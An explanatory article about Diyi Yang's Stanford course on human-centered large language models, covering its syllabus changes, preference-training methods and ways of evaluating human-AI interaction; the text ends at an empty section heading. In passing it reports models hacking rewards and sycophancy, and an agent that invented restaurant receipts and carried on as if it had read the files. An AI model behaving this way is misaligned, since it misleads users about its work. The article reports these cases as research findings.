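# Stanford CS 329X: Diyi Yang's Course on Human-Centered Large Language Models

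## What is CS 329X, and how has it changed since 2023?

CS 329X is a research seminar at Stanford University about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the people who use them or are affected by them. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, first taught it in spring 2023 as "Human-Centered NLP", after natural language processing, the branch of computer science that builds systems to handle human language. It has been called "Human-Centered LLMs" since fall 2024. The fourth edition is now ending. The schedule from Stanford (2026) lists project presentations on 2 December 2026 and final reports due on 9 December.

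The course combines NLP with human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computer systems. In *Intro to Human Centered LLMs*, the opening lecture of fall 2025, Yang gave a practical reason for the pairing. NLP researchers know how to prepare data and how to train, evaluate and deploy a model, while HCI researchers know how to imitate natural conditions of use, collect feedback from people and design interactions. A researcher with only NLP skills can build a model that scores well but that nobody can use, and an HCI researcher without NLP skills can find out why but can't repair it.

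Students need less technical background than they did in 2023, when Yang required one of two Stanford NLP courses (CS 224N or CS 224U) or an equivalent. By 2024 she only recommended such a course, and the introductory CS 124 was also enough. She still expects students to be able to program in Python and to know basic ideas such as the difference between training data and test data.

### What a language model is, and where people come in

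A language model gives every possible next word a probability based on the words so far, P(next word | words so far). To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In *The Ultimate Crash into LLMs*, the technical lecture of the course's first weeks, Yang explained that researchers don't score such a model on accuracy because nobody can reliably guess the next word, so every model would look bad. They measure perplexity instead, which is low when the model gives high probability to text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

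Making a model starts with data. OpenAI trained the first GPT, built in 2018, on about 7,000 books. It trained GPT-3 on a large crawl of the web, English Wikipedia and two collections of books, and has not disclosed the sources for GPT-3.5 and its successors. In pretraining, the model learns general knowledge of language by predicting the next word across all this text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to particular tasks with a much smaller set of labeled examples. One common kind, instruction tuning, uses pairs of an instruction and a good response. Yang pointed out that these pairs are expensive to collect, that a request for a story has no single right answer, and that the training penalizes every wrong word equally although some mistakes matter far more than others. Developers therefore usually add a step in which people compare outputs and the model learns from their preferences. They then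 evaluate and deploy the model.

Yang's main claim is that people matter at every stage of NLP work. In the first lecture, *Human-Centered NLP*, Yang divided that work into six stages (formulating the task, collecting data, processing data, training, evaluation and deployment) and gave examples for four of them.

The data example compared two sets of questions. Crowdworkers wrote the questions for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset while looking at a Wikipedia passage. They tended to repeat the passage's words, so a model could do well by matching words. Google's Natural Questions is closer to how people ask questions in practice, because it started with real Google search queries and annotators looked for the answers afterwards.

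On training, Yang cited OpenAI's finding that its labelers preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT had been trained on human demonstrations and rankings. The slide's heading was "Maybe More Human-Centered Model Training". The "maybe" is fair, because the labelers' preference is good evidence that the model had become more useful to them, but not necessarily to other people.

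The evaluation example was a system that answers questions about pictures. When asked what a moustache was made of, it correctly answered "banana". It gave the same answer when the researchers cut the question down to "What?", so they could infer very little from the correct answer about whether the system understood the question. Yang's deployment example was translation. Some languages mark the gender of a noun and others don't. When the original sentence leaves the gender open, no amount of training will supply it, so the interface has to let the user choose. Of the four examples, this one best supports bringing in HCI, because a better model would not remove the problem.

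Students and staff later expanded the claim into a book-length survey. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should address human concerns from the design of the system onward, not only in a brief phase after pretraining. They group the people involved into data workers, developers, end users and indirect stakeholders. Data workers include annotators who rank outputs, moderators who read disturbing material, and the many people whose writing on the web went into the training data without their knowledge. Developers' own values shape choices such as which text passes a quality filter. Indirect stakeholders never use the system but have a stake in its output, such as a patient whose doctor uses an LLM to take clinical notes.

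### The definition

In 2023, the course's first definition of human-centered NLP was a sentence Yang credited to ChatGPT. It defined the term as building systems "attuned to the needs and preferences of human users" and considering their ethical and social implications. On the next slide, she asked what a right definition would be if this one was wrong. In fall 2024, Yang's *Intro to Human Centered LLMs* kept the sentence nearly word for word but no longer credited ChatGPT.

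In 2025 Yang rewrote her definition of a human-centered LLM. The new definition describes designing and developing AI systems that "prioritize human needs, preferences and experiences" and considering their ethical and social implications, so that the systems are trustworthy and beneficial to humans. It covers more than language processing and, unlike the old one, states a purpose.

This definition is still loose, because it doesn't specify whose preferences count when people disagree, or what a developer should do when a user prefers something that doesn't benefit them. A chatbot that flatters its users, for example, may satisfy their preferences without benefiting them. Yang added a slide on this problem, known as sycophancy, to the 2025 opening lecture. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that human-centered aims "tend to resist universal solutions", because the best course depends on whom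 one asks and how one defines harm and benefit.

A two-column slide that Yang has shown in both 2024 and 2025 may be more useful than the definition. The "LLMs" column lists reasoning, benchmarking, robustness, generalization, verification, infrastructure, efficiency, scalability and interpretability. The "People" column lists personality, social factors, culture and value, privacy, ethics, fairness, interaction, trust and positive impact. A conventional course on language models would teach roughly the first column, while CS 329X is mostly about the second. The two overlap, though. Interpretability, the effort to understand what goes on inside a model, is in the "LLMs" column, yet Ziems and colleagues treat it as part of deploying a model responsibly, since people can hardly judge when to trust a system that nobody can explain.

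### Four editions

The course has run in spring 2023, fall 2024, fall 2025 and fall 2026. It did not run in the 2023–24 academic year, for which Stanford's page of Yang's courses lists only CS 224N and a class on NLP for computational social science. An archived schedule has "2324" in its file name, but it lists the first class on Monday 3 April, a date that fits 2023 and not 2024.

In 2024 and 2025, Yang divided the term into two parts. Roughly the first five weeks covered the same "foundational basics" in both years: an introduction to NLP and HCI, learning from human preferences, individual versus collective preferences, data, design thinking, and how to enable and evaluate interaction between people and AI. The remaining weeks covered "cutting-edge topics", with Yang lecturing for 45 minutes before students held small-group discussions or debates. Nearly all the changes between the two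 years were in this second part.

| Topic | Spring 2023 | Fall 2024 | Fall 2025 | Fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Session | Session | Session | Session |
| Design thinking | Session | Session | Session | None |
| Culture and values | Session | Session | Session | None |
| Individual vs. collective preferences | None | Session | Session | None |
| AI governance | Guest lecture | None | None | None |
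| Generative interfaces | None | None | Session | Session |
| AI companions | None | None | Session | Session |
| Future of work | None | Part of a session on creativity and productivity | Session | Session |
| Human-agent collaboration | None | Part of a session on human-AI interaction | Part of a session on human-AI interaction | Session |

Most of the newcomers had been in the course already as minor items. Yang, in *Summary and Open Questions in Human Centered LLMs*, the closing lecture of 2024, recalled ten minutes on natural language as a new kind of interface, inside the session on design thinking. A year later the subject had a session of its own, which also covered generative interfaces, where a model produces the screen or tool a user needs instead of replying in a fixed chat window. Companionship and changes to the workforce were single lines on a 2024 slide about social implications.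 By 2025 each filled a session, and Yang, in *Future of Work*, set students to compare how AI agents perform economically valuable tasks. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often by operating other software.)

Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to machines, gained and lost prominence faster. Stanford's published list for fall 2024 included it as a reading topic for a class on risks, trust and safety. In 2025, Yang lectured on it briefly in a session called *Anthropomorphism*, where a guest had most of the hour. The 2026 schedule has no session of that name, but it includes a guest lecture on overreliance and sycophancy, two problems that can arise when people treat a chatbot as a trusted acquaintance.

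The 2026 edition focuses the most on interaction. From 7 to 26 October, Yang scheduled six consecutive classes on human-AI interaction, its evaluation, collaboration with agents, full-stack systems, generative interaction and the future of work. In 2023, human-AI collaboration had one class, in late May. Judging by the session titles, the new classes displaced design thinking, culture, and individual versus collective preferences. Other classes may well still cover those topics, because the 2026 course description still mentions human-centered design and personalization. The 2023 description also included fairness and accessibility, but neither word appears in the 2026 description.

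Stanford's spring 2023 schedule included a guest lecture on governance by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No later edition has had one. The omission fits a course about how to build models, but it leaves a gap. Ziems and colleagues note that laws and high-level guidelines miss the details of real use and lag behind the models, which gives engineers good reason both to take responsibility themselves and to learn how the rules are made.

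### Staff and guest lecturers

Yang designed the first edition with Sherry Wu of Carnegie Mellon University, and Rishi Bommasani was the course assistant. Both gave guest lectures that spring, Wu on interactive visualization and Bommasani on ethics. Other guests were Joon Sung Park, who simulates human behavior with language models; Eric Wallace, who spoke on privacy and security; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In 2024 the teaching staff were Yang, Rose E. Wang and Caleb Ziems, who was later the first author of the class's survey.

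The six guests in 2024 spoke mostly about applications: education, mental health, robotics, social science, social simulation and multilingual models. Yang had also planned a lecture by Esin Durmus of Anthropic on sociotechnical alignment, but Durmus is not among the six guests Yang thanked at the end. The course had nine guests in 2025, and several of the subjects Yang listed in *Open Questions in Human Centered LLMs* concerned who controls a model and whose values it reflects. Taylor Sorensen spoke on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make models reflect the differing values of many people, and Dora Zhao and Michelle Lam each spoke on giving users more control. The 2026 schedule has eight guests in five classes, including Kunal Handa of Anthropic, Emma Pierson of UC Berkeley and, for the second year, Myra Cheng of Stanford.

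### Grading

A research project has always carried more than half the grade. What surrounds it has changed each year.

| Component | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Homework | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Written summary of a lecture | 15% | None | None |
| Peer review | None | 10% | 10% |
| Class-level report | None | 10% | None |
| Discussion | None | None | 5% |
| Participation | 5% | 5% | 3% |

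The 2025 column adds up to 103%, as Yang pointed out on the slide. In 2023, the largest part of the project after the final report was an experiment protocol, worth 20%, in which students described their study before running it. From 2024, a proposal and a midway report replaced the protocol, and each student reviewed two classmates' midway reports in the format used by scientific conferences. The class-level report, which grew into the survey by Ziems and colleagues, counted toward the grade only in 2024. Its ten points went to homework in 2025, and the number of assignments rose to three in 2026.

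In 2024 and 2025, Yang let students use tools such as ChatGPT only to make their writing clearer. They had to credit the tools, and the ideas had to be their own.

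## How does the course teach models to learn from human preferences, and whose?

In fall 2025, Yang spent one lecture on algorithms for training models on human judgments and most of the next on whose judgments should be used. People can give feedback as labels, edits, ratings, written comments or even eye movements. In *Learning from Human Preferences*, Yang sorted the ways of using this feedback by what the developer changes: the training data, the loss function (the number that training minimizes) or the model's parameters.

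Yang's example of changing the data was a 2021 project by Christy Dennison and Irene Solaiman, the course's 2023 guest on governance. They chose sensitive topics, described how a model should behave on each, and fine-tuned a model on questions and answers they wrote to show that behavior. Sean Welleck and colleagues instead changed the loss function, adding a penalty for giving high probability to unwanted words. Penalizing words already in the text makes the model repeat itself less. For changing the parameters, Yang showed methods that adjust a small share of them using a little interaction data. These categories overlap, since training on new data also changes the parameters.

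### From ratings to a reward

Most of the lecture was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people would score highly. Yang's example was summarizing a news report about a magnitude 4.2 earthquake in San Francisco. One summary mentions the earthquake, minor property damage and no injuries, and scores 8.0. Another mentions the Bay Area's good weather, earthquakes and wildfires, and scores 1.2. If every output o for a prompt q had such a score, R(q,o), training could simply raise the average score.

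Having a person score every output during training would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores. People's scores are also noisy. Yang asked whether a third summary, which wrongly reports massive damage, deserved 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2. People can often compare two summaries more reliably than they can score one, so developers collect comparisons instead of scores.

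The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects comparisons to scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers output o_w (the winner) to o_l (the loser) at σ(R(q,o_w) − R(q,o_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. The reward model's loss for one comparison is

−log σ(R(q,o_w) − R(q,o_l)).

The scores of the two earthquake summaries differ by 6.8 points. If the human preferred the accurate one, the loss is about 0.001 and training barely changes the reward model. If the human preferred the one about the weather, the loss is about 6.8 and training pushes the two scores toward each other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 108.0 and 101.2 would give the same losses.

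The developer then makes a copy of the pretrained model and trains it to maximize

R(q,o) = RM(q,o) − β log(p_RL(q,o) / p_PT(q,o)).

RM is the reward model's score for an output, p_RL is the probability that the copy assigns to that output, and p_PT is the probability that the original assigns to it. The second term penalizes the copy for drifting away from the original. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points for an output that the copy is ten times as likely to produce as the original. Without the penalty, the copy could drift into odd text that the reward model scores highly but no person would like.

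Yang taught proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm for this step. PPO compares each word's probability before and after an update and limits how far the ratio can usefully move from 1. If the limit is 0.2, the model gains nothing from raising a good word's probability by more than 20% in one update, so a few lucky samples can't change the model too much.

### Removing the reward model

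In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model, which they named direct preference optimization (DPO). Their derivation starts from a known result, the best possible policy (a model's probabilities for its outputs) under the penalized reward:

π*(o|q) = π_ref(o|q) · exp(R(q,o)/β) / Z(q).

Here π_ref is the starting model. The formula multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(q) so that the probabilities add up to 1. In practice nobody can calculate Z(q), because it is a sum over every possible output. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

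R(q,o) = β log(π*(o|q) / π_ref(o|q)) + β log Z(q).

The Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(q) depends on the prompt and not on the output, so β log Z(q) is the same in both rewards and cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can calculate from the language model alone:

−log σ(β log(π(o_w|q) / π_ref(o_w|q)) − β log(π(o_l|q) / π_ref(o_l|q))).

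Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The winner is then about seven times as likely as before training, and the loser about a third as likely. After scaling by β, the difference is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.57, and the loss is about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69, so the model has improved, but not by much.

The same formulas show why the choice of annotators matters so much. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the reward difference that fits their choices is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that initially gave the two answers equal probability would end up choosing A about 98% of the time, so the other 40% of annotators would rarely see the answer they prefer. The model would reproduce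 the 60–40 split only at β = 1.

### Whose preferences?

Yang began the next 2025 lecture, *Preference Tuning & Alignment*, with objections to RLHF. Human preferences can be unreliable. Models hack their rewards by finding ways to score well without doing the task well. Annotators may reward long answers that seem authoritative and helpful, whether or not they are true, and sycophancy can arise in a similar way. Yang also asked who provides the feedback and whose values end up in the model.

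InstructGPT, the OpenAI model from Yang's first lecture, was trained on the preferences of about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, according to *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), a university lecture. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs, so a small group supplied a large number of comparisons. The prompts came from users of OpenAI's programming interface, who were disproportionately English-speaking and comfortable with technology. A more accurate reward model would have copied the preferences in this data more faithfully, but the people who supplied the data would have been no more representative.

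Students in 2024 also raised the annotators' own interests. In *The Ultimate Crash into LLMs & RLHF + DPO*, Yang listed their questions, including whether labeling could become well-paid work in developed countries and whether universal values exist. She then asked the class to vote on whether annotation should pay more in developing countries.

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) measured how alignment affects people in different countries. They compared nine open models at successive stages of training: two 7-billion-parameter base models (Llama 2 and Mistral), three versions after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and four finished chat models.

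To test dialects, they used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The model read each transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to name the word. The base Llama 2 model was right about 5% of the time and the base Mistral model about 8%, with little difference between American, Indian and Nigerian English. Fine-tuning improved accuracy for all three dialects, but not equally. The table gives the gain in accuracy over Mistral, in percentage points.

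| Model after supervised fine-tuning | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Over the whole alignment process, the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. Preference tuning contributed far less to this than supervised fine-tuning, so recruiting more diverse annotators to compare outputs would probably leave most of the gap in place.

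To compare opinions, the researchers took 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered and measured how closely each model's answers matched each country's. The base version of Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The chat version was also closer to American than to Jordanian opinion by 4.5 points, up from 0.3 in the base version, and closer to American than to Chinese opinion by 3.1 points, up from 1.4. German and Australian opinion did not fall significantly further behind American opinion.

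The results for other languages were better, with reading comprehension improving in most of the nine tested, even though the developers mainly wanted English assistants. One fine-tuning dataset was accidentally 13.1% non-English, and models trained on it improved in most languages. Zephyr, whose fine-tuning data was 99.9% English, got worse at finding answers in a passage in six of the nine languages.

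In the opening lecture of 2025, Yang illustrated the study with a finding about Starling, an open reward model. Starling gives higher scores to an assistant that claims to come from an English-speaking Western country than to one that claims to come from the Middle East or Africa. Ryan and colleagues also tested Starling on 554 questions about countries from Reddit, and its ranking of countries closely matched that of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be identical). But the chat model trained with Starling did not reproduce this ranking. Its answers about countries stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral, perhaps because such questions rarely came up in preference training.

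Two features of the design limit the conclusions. The researchers used released models instead of training their own, so they could not isolate the effect of any one decision. Three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's comparisons, so the preferences mostly did not come directly from people.

The numbers come from small models from 2023 and may not hold for current ones. At the end of 2025, Yang still listed global representation and dialects as open questions. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which cites the study, analyzes how LLMs simulate the values of different countries. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about judging a model's values from its answers alone. In one of the areas of organizational decision-making it covers, models made about equally accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how well their decision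 process matched the organization's values. Two models could likewise agree with a country's survey answers for different reasons.

### Writing the values down

The first remedy in Yang's lecture was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. When the model gives a harmful response, they ask it to criticize the response using one of the principles and then revise it. They then train the model on the original prompt paired with the revision. An AI system also compares outputs in place of human annotators, an approach known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

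*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate a constitution but can't see why crowdworkers chose one answer over another. That is an advantage, but one principle on Yang's slides concerns content that is objectionable by "commonsense ethical and moral standards", and people disagree about what those are.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to help write the constitution. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant or offensive, which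 left 275.

To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated share of each group that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.77. If 95% and 60% agree, it scores 0.57, even if the first group is much larger. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

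They then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness, and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The multiplication softens this only for groups that the sorting detects, so it doesn't protect a small minority spread across both groups. There is also no direct evidence that the public's principles caused the drop in bias. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model adheres to its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

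Yang followed this with a study in which Arash Ahmadian and colleagues asked native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that could lead to harmful answers and to mark each harm as global or local. A harm was local if recognizing it required knowledge of the culture or history. Training on data derived from these prompts reduced harm in every language. However, GPT-4 decided which of two responses was better, so the speakers determined which harms the data covered but not what counted as a good answer.

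### Keeping the disagreement

A constitution still gives everyone the same model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, proposes three ways for a model to reflect disagreement, such as disagreement over whether a city should ban cars from its center.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives all the reasonable answers, in this case the main positions for and against a ban. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
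- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully takes on a perspective when asked, such as that of a shopkeeper or a cyclist.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model's answers match those of a population. If 60% of residents favor a ban, it favors one in 60% of its replies.

Distributional pluralism is the hardest kind to reconcile with ordinary preference training, as the earlier calculation with 60% of annotators suggests. In the 2024 version of the lecture, Yang showed survey results under a heading stating that current alignment reduces this kind of pluralism with respect to internet users. Whether a model should have it is a separate question, because a distribution is useful for simulating a survey, but someone who asks for advice sees only one of the possible replies.

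Overton pluralism seems more useful there, and it fits existing training better. Ziems and colleagues report the view that long chatbot answers already tend to include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system combined several community-specific models and needed another model to merge their outputs. The developer still has to decide which views count as reasonable.

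### One person's preferences

Steerable pluralism includes personalization, which fits a model to a single user. RLHF is poorly suited to this because it needs thousands of comparisons. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, including Yang, 2024) introduced DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), a method that needs fewer than ten examples of the user's writing.

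DITTO starts with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the examples. The model then writes responses to the same prompts, and the method assumes that the user would prefer the original example to all of them. This turns a handful of examples into a large set of comparisons for DPO. The cycle repeats with fresh responses. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons are between the user's text and the current model's, 20% are between the user's text and an earlier version's, and 10% are between a newer version of the model and an older one. Those last pairs rest on the assumption that the model keeps improving, which the researchers could not guarantee. Leaving them out lowered performance by only 2 percentage points in their tests.

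Shaikh and colleagues had 16 people, many of them PhD students used to prompting LLMs, write example emails and then choose between pairs of new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO, running on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, won 68.8% of its comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning won 55.5%, GPT-4 with the user's examples in the prompt 51.6%, GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote and refined 46.9%, and GPT-4 with no guidance 27.3%. GPT-4's emails often used stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well". The study is small and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the margins may not hold today. The low score for self-written prompts is still informative because these participants were likely to be good at prompting, yet found it easier to show what they wanted than to describe it.

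In the first assignment of both 2024 and 2025, students labeled their own preferences and tuned a model on them. Yang told them in her slides to "Take annotation seriously!" Because each student was both annotator and user, the assignment didn't raise the question of whose preferences count. The default course project in 2024 did, because it was to use the whole class's labels.

SALT-NLP's *CS329X HW2* (2025), published by Yang's research group, asks students to make a model write emails in their own style in four ways:

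1. describing the style in a prompt;
2. supervised fine-tuning on synthetic personalized examples;
3. RLAIF, with a reward model that scores emails against a personalized rubric;
4. DITTO, which was optional for students taking the course for three units and required for those taking it for four.

Students could earn 20 bonus points by choosing a task other than email. They ran the training from a laptop through Tinker, a Thinking Machines Lab service that does the heavy computation remotely. Comparing the four methods on their own writing is a good exercise because students can check each method's score against the emails it produces. According to Stanford, the first assignment in 2026 came out on 28 September, two days before the lecture on preferences.

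### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Preference training is now one of several training stages. In *The Post-Training Frontier*, a lecture for another Stanford course, Sharma (2026) placed it after pretraining, "mid-training" on more targeted material, and supervised fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning and Alignment*, Heintz (2026) described it as a way to improve general answer quality and safety, and placed it before reinforcement learning on tasks with strong rewards, such as coding, mathematics and tool use.

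For many of those tasks, a program can check the result, for example by running the code, so no one has to predict what a person would prefer. Training a model with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Park (2026) taught it after RLHF and DPO, together with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. These methods do little for the problems in Yang's second lecture, because no program can check whether an email sounds like its author or whether an answer about a car ban is fair to both sides. For those problems, developers still need people's judgments or an AI system's imitation of them.

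In slides that Stanford published for a 2025 class on human-AI interaction, Yang pointed out that annotators usually judge one response at a time, which can reward responses that don't help the user in the long run. For instance, a model that guesses what the user meant may look better than one that asks, even if the guess ends up wasting the user's time. CollabLLM, by Shirley Wu and colleagues, instead rewards a model for how well the whole conversation achieves the user's goal and for the user's experience, measured partly by the amount of text. The amount of text is a crude measure, since a conversation may also be short because the user gave up.

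## How does the course teach students to judge a model's effects on people?

Researchers often compare coding models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task produces working code. A high score means the model can solve the tasks, but not that programmers get more done with it. In *Enabling Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Yang presented a study in which developers with AI tools thought they were 20% faster but were actually 19% slower. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, allowing early-2025 AI tools on a random selection of the tasks. In a 2026 follow-up, METR found signs of a speedup with newer tools, but the effect was hard to measure because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The developers' misjudgment in the first study still matters because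 many evaluations rely on asking users how much a tool helped them.

In *Evaluate Human-AI Interaction*, Yang distinguished intrinsic evaluation, which tests the model by itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which tests how much it helps in a real application. Her example was Rehearsal, a system she built with Omar Shaikh and colleagues, in which an LLM plays an angry person so that users can practice resolving conflicts. Users who practiced with Rehearsal later handled an actual conflict better than a control group given static training, but they did not score significantly better on a knowledge test. Confidence fell in both groups, but more among those who used Rehearsal, perhaps because practice showed them how hard the skill is. If the researchers had measured only knowledge or confidence, Rehearsal would have looked ineffective or even harmful.

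### Designing and enabling an interaction

Yang teaches evaluation as the last of three steps. Students first ask why a person and a model should interact (design), then how to make the interaction work (enable), then whether it achieved its purpose (evaluate).

In *HCI & Design Thinking*, Yang introduced design using the example of doors that people push when they should pull. Someone who wants to reach the next room has to work out how to operate the door, much as someone with a task for a chatbot has to work out how to prompt it. Yang blamed this on a habit of starting from a technology and then looking for a use for it.

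As a remedy, she taught the "double diamond", in which designers explore a problem widely and narrow it down, then do the same for solutions, and repeat the process as they learn more. To reframe the problem, they keep asking why. Suppose the goal is to make writing faster. If typing errors slow people down, they need autocorrect. If they know the phrase but are slow to type it, they need a suggested phrase. If they are stuck on a blank page, they may need a whole draft.

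Students learn several ways to find out which problem people have:

- **Interviews:** Yang favored a set of open-ended questions with room for follow-ups. She suggested about 12 participants and a minimum of five, or stopping when the findings converge. Several researchers then label the themes in the transcripts and check how well they agree.
- **Prototypes:** These range from paper sketches to working systems. In a "Wizard of Oz" prototype, a hidden person plays the computer. Yang warned that this works less well for AI, because a person can't easily imitate a model's errors.
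- **Think-aloud studies:** The researcher gives participants a task but not instructions for doing it, and asks them to voice whatever they are thinking. The researcher interrupts as little as possible and saves questions for the end.

With so few participants, these methods can reveal that a problem exists but not how common it is.

One of the four debate prompts Yang set in 2025 was "The best interface is no interface." In its favor, the design lecture quoted the computer scientist Mark Weiser's view that the most profound technologies disappear into everyday life, as email autocomplete nearly has. But the lecture also included the counterargument that language is imprecise, so conversation suits personal tasks better than critical ones, where users need to see and control exactly what the system will do.

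For the second step, Yang covered research on why models make poor partners. Shaikh and colleagues counted "grounding acts", such as asking a clarifying question, and found that models used fewer of them as DPO training went on. Collaborative Gym, by Yijia Shao and colleagues, lets an agent choose at each point whether to act, send a message or leave a step to the person. The best collaborative agents outperformed fully autonomous ones at planning travel, writing about related research and analyzing tables. The agents were tested in two settings, one with real people and one with simulated users. Communication was still the most common failure, affecting 65% of sessions in one setting and 80% in the other. In a typical failure, the agent worked without telling the user what it was doing.

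### How, what, who and when

Yang organized evaluation around four questions. The first, how to evaluate, includes choosing between numbers, which show what happened, and interviews or observations, which help explain why. It also includes choosing a metric. In CoAuthor, a study of 63 people writing with GPT-3 over 1,445 sessions, the writers accepted 72.3% of the suggestions they received. But an accepted suggestion doesn't necessarily contribute an idea, so the researchers counted the names of people, places and things that GPT-3 introduced and the writer later reused. This count is a lower bound on the ideas writers took from GPT-3, since a writer can take up an idea without repeating a name.

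The second question is what to evaluate. Yang recommended testing the whole system, including the interface, because a model may write good suggestions that arrive too late to be useful.

The third is who evaluates it. Teachers, for example, need to test a tool made for teachers. Simulated users are cheaper, but Yang considered them useful only for very early checks, because they don't represent real people well and developers may tune a system to suit the simulation.

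The fourth is when to measure the effects. In a session of an hour or so, people may rate a tool highly because it seems new. Tao Long and colleagues followed users for longer and found that their ratings of the tool's usefulness rose after a period of familiarization, by which time they could anticipate the outputs and had learned to customize their prompts.

Question wording also matters, since a question like "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" assumes that A is more fluent. Yang asked students to report their exact wording, the question order and who their annotators were, because researchers have no standard method and often can't compare results across studies.

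These difficulties give some support to another debate prompt, "Human evaluation slows innovation in LLM development." A study that takes several weeks may finish after a newer model has replaced the one it tested, while an automated test can score hundreds of versions. But fast tests speed up progress only toward what they measure, and neither pass@k nor a simulated user would have shown that the METR developers were slower. The sensible compromise, which is close to Yang's, is to automate the early checks and then test on people before relying on a claim that a system helps them.

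### Do people and AI do better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 results, people and AI together did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor diagnoses 80. If the doctor uses the system but sometimes overrules it when it is right, they might reach 86 together, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the system alone. To do better than either alone, the doctor has to know when the system is wrong.

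Yang showed the class that human-AI combinations performed worse in decision-making tasks and significantly better in content-creation tasks. Combining the two improved performance when people alone were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested older systems that gave a recommendation, not chatbots that could discuss one.

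More recent work in the course is somewhat more encouraging. Yang reported that CollabLLM, the model trained on whole conversations, saved users more than 10% of their time. In a study by Zora Wang and colleagues that Yang taught in the session on work, agents were 88% faster than professionals and cost 90–96% less, but produced lower-quality work and often fabricated data. One agent, asked to list a company's restaurant receipts, made up restaurants such as "Pizza Palace" and continued as if it had read the files. When people took over the steps that were hard to program, the agent could complete the rest.

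A third prompt for debate was "Once AI outperforms humans, human-AI collaboration becomes irrelevant." Vaccaro and colleagues' results support this for decisions with a known right answer, where a weaker human partner tends to lower the score. They provide less evidence about work in which the person decides what counts as a good result, such as planning their own trip. The prompt also leaves out whether people want to give up the work.

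### Which work do people want automated?

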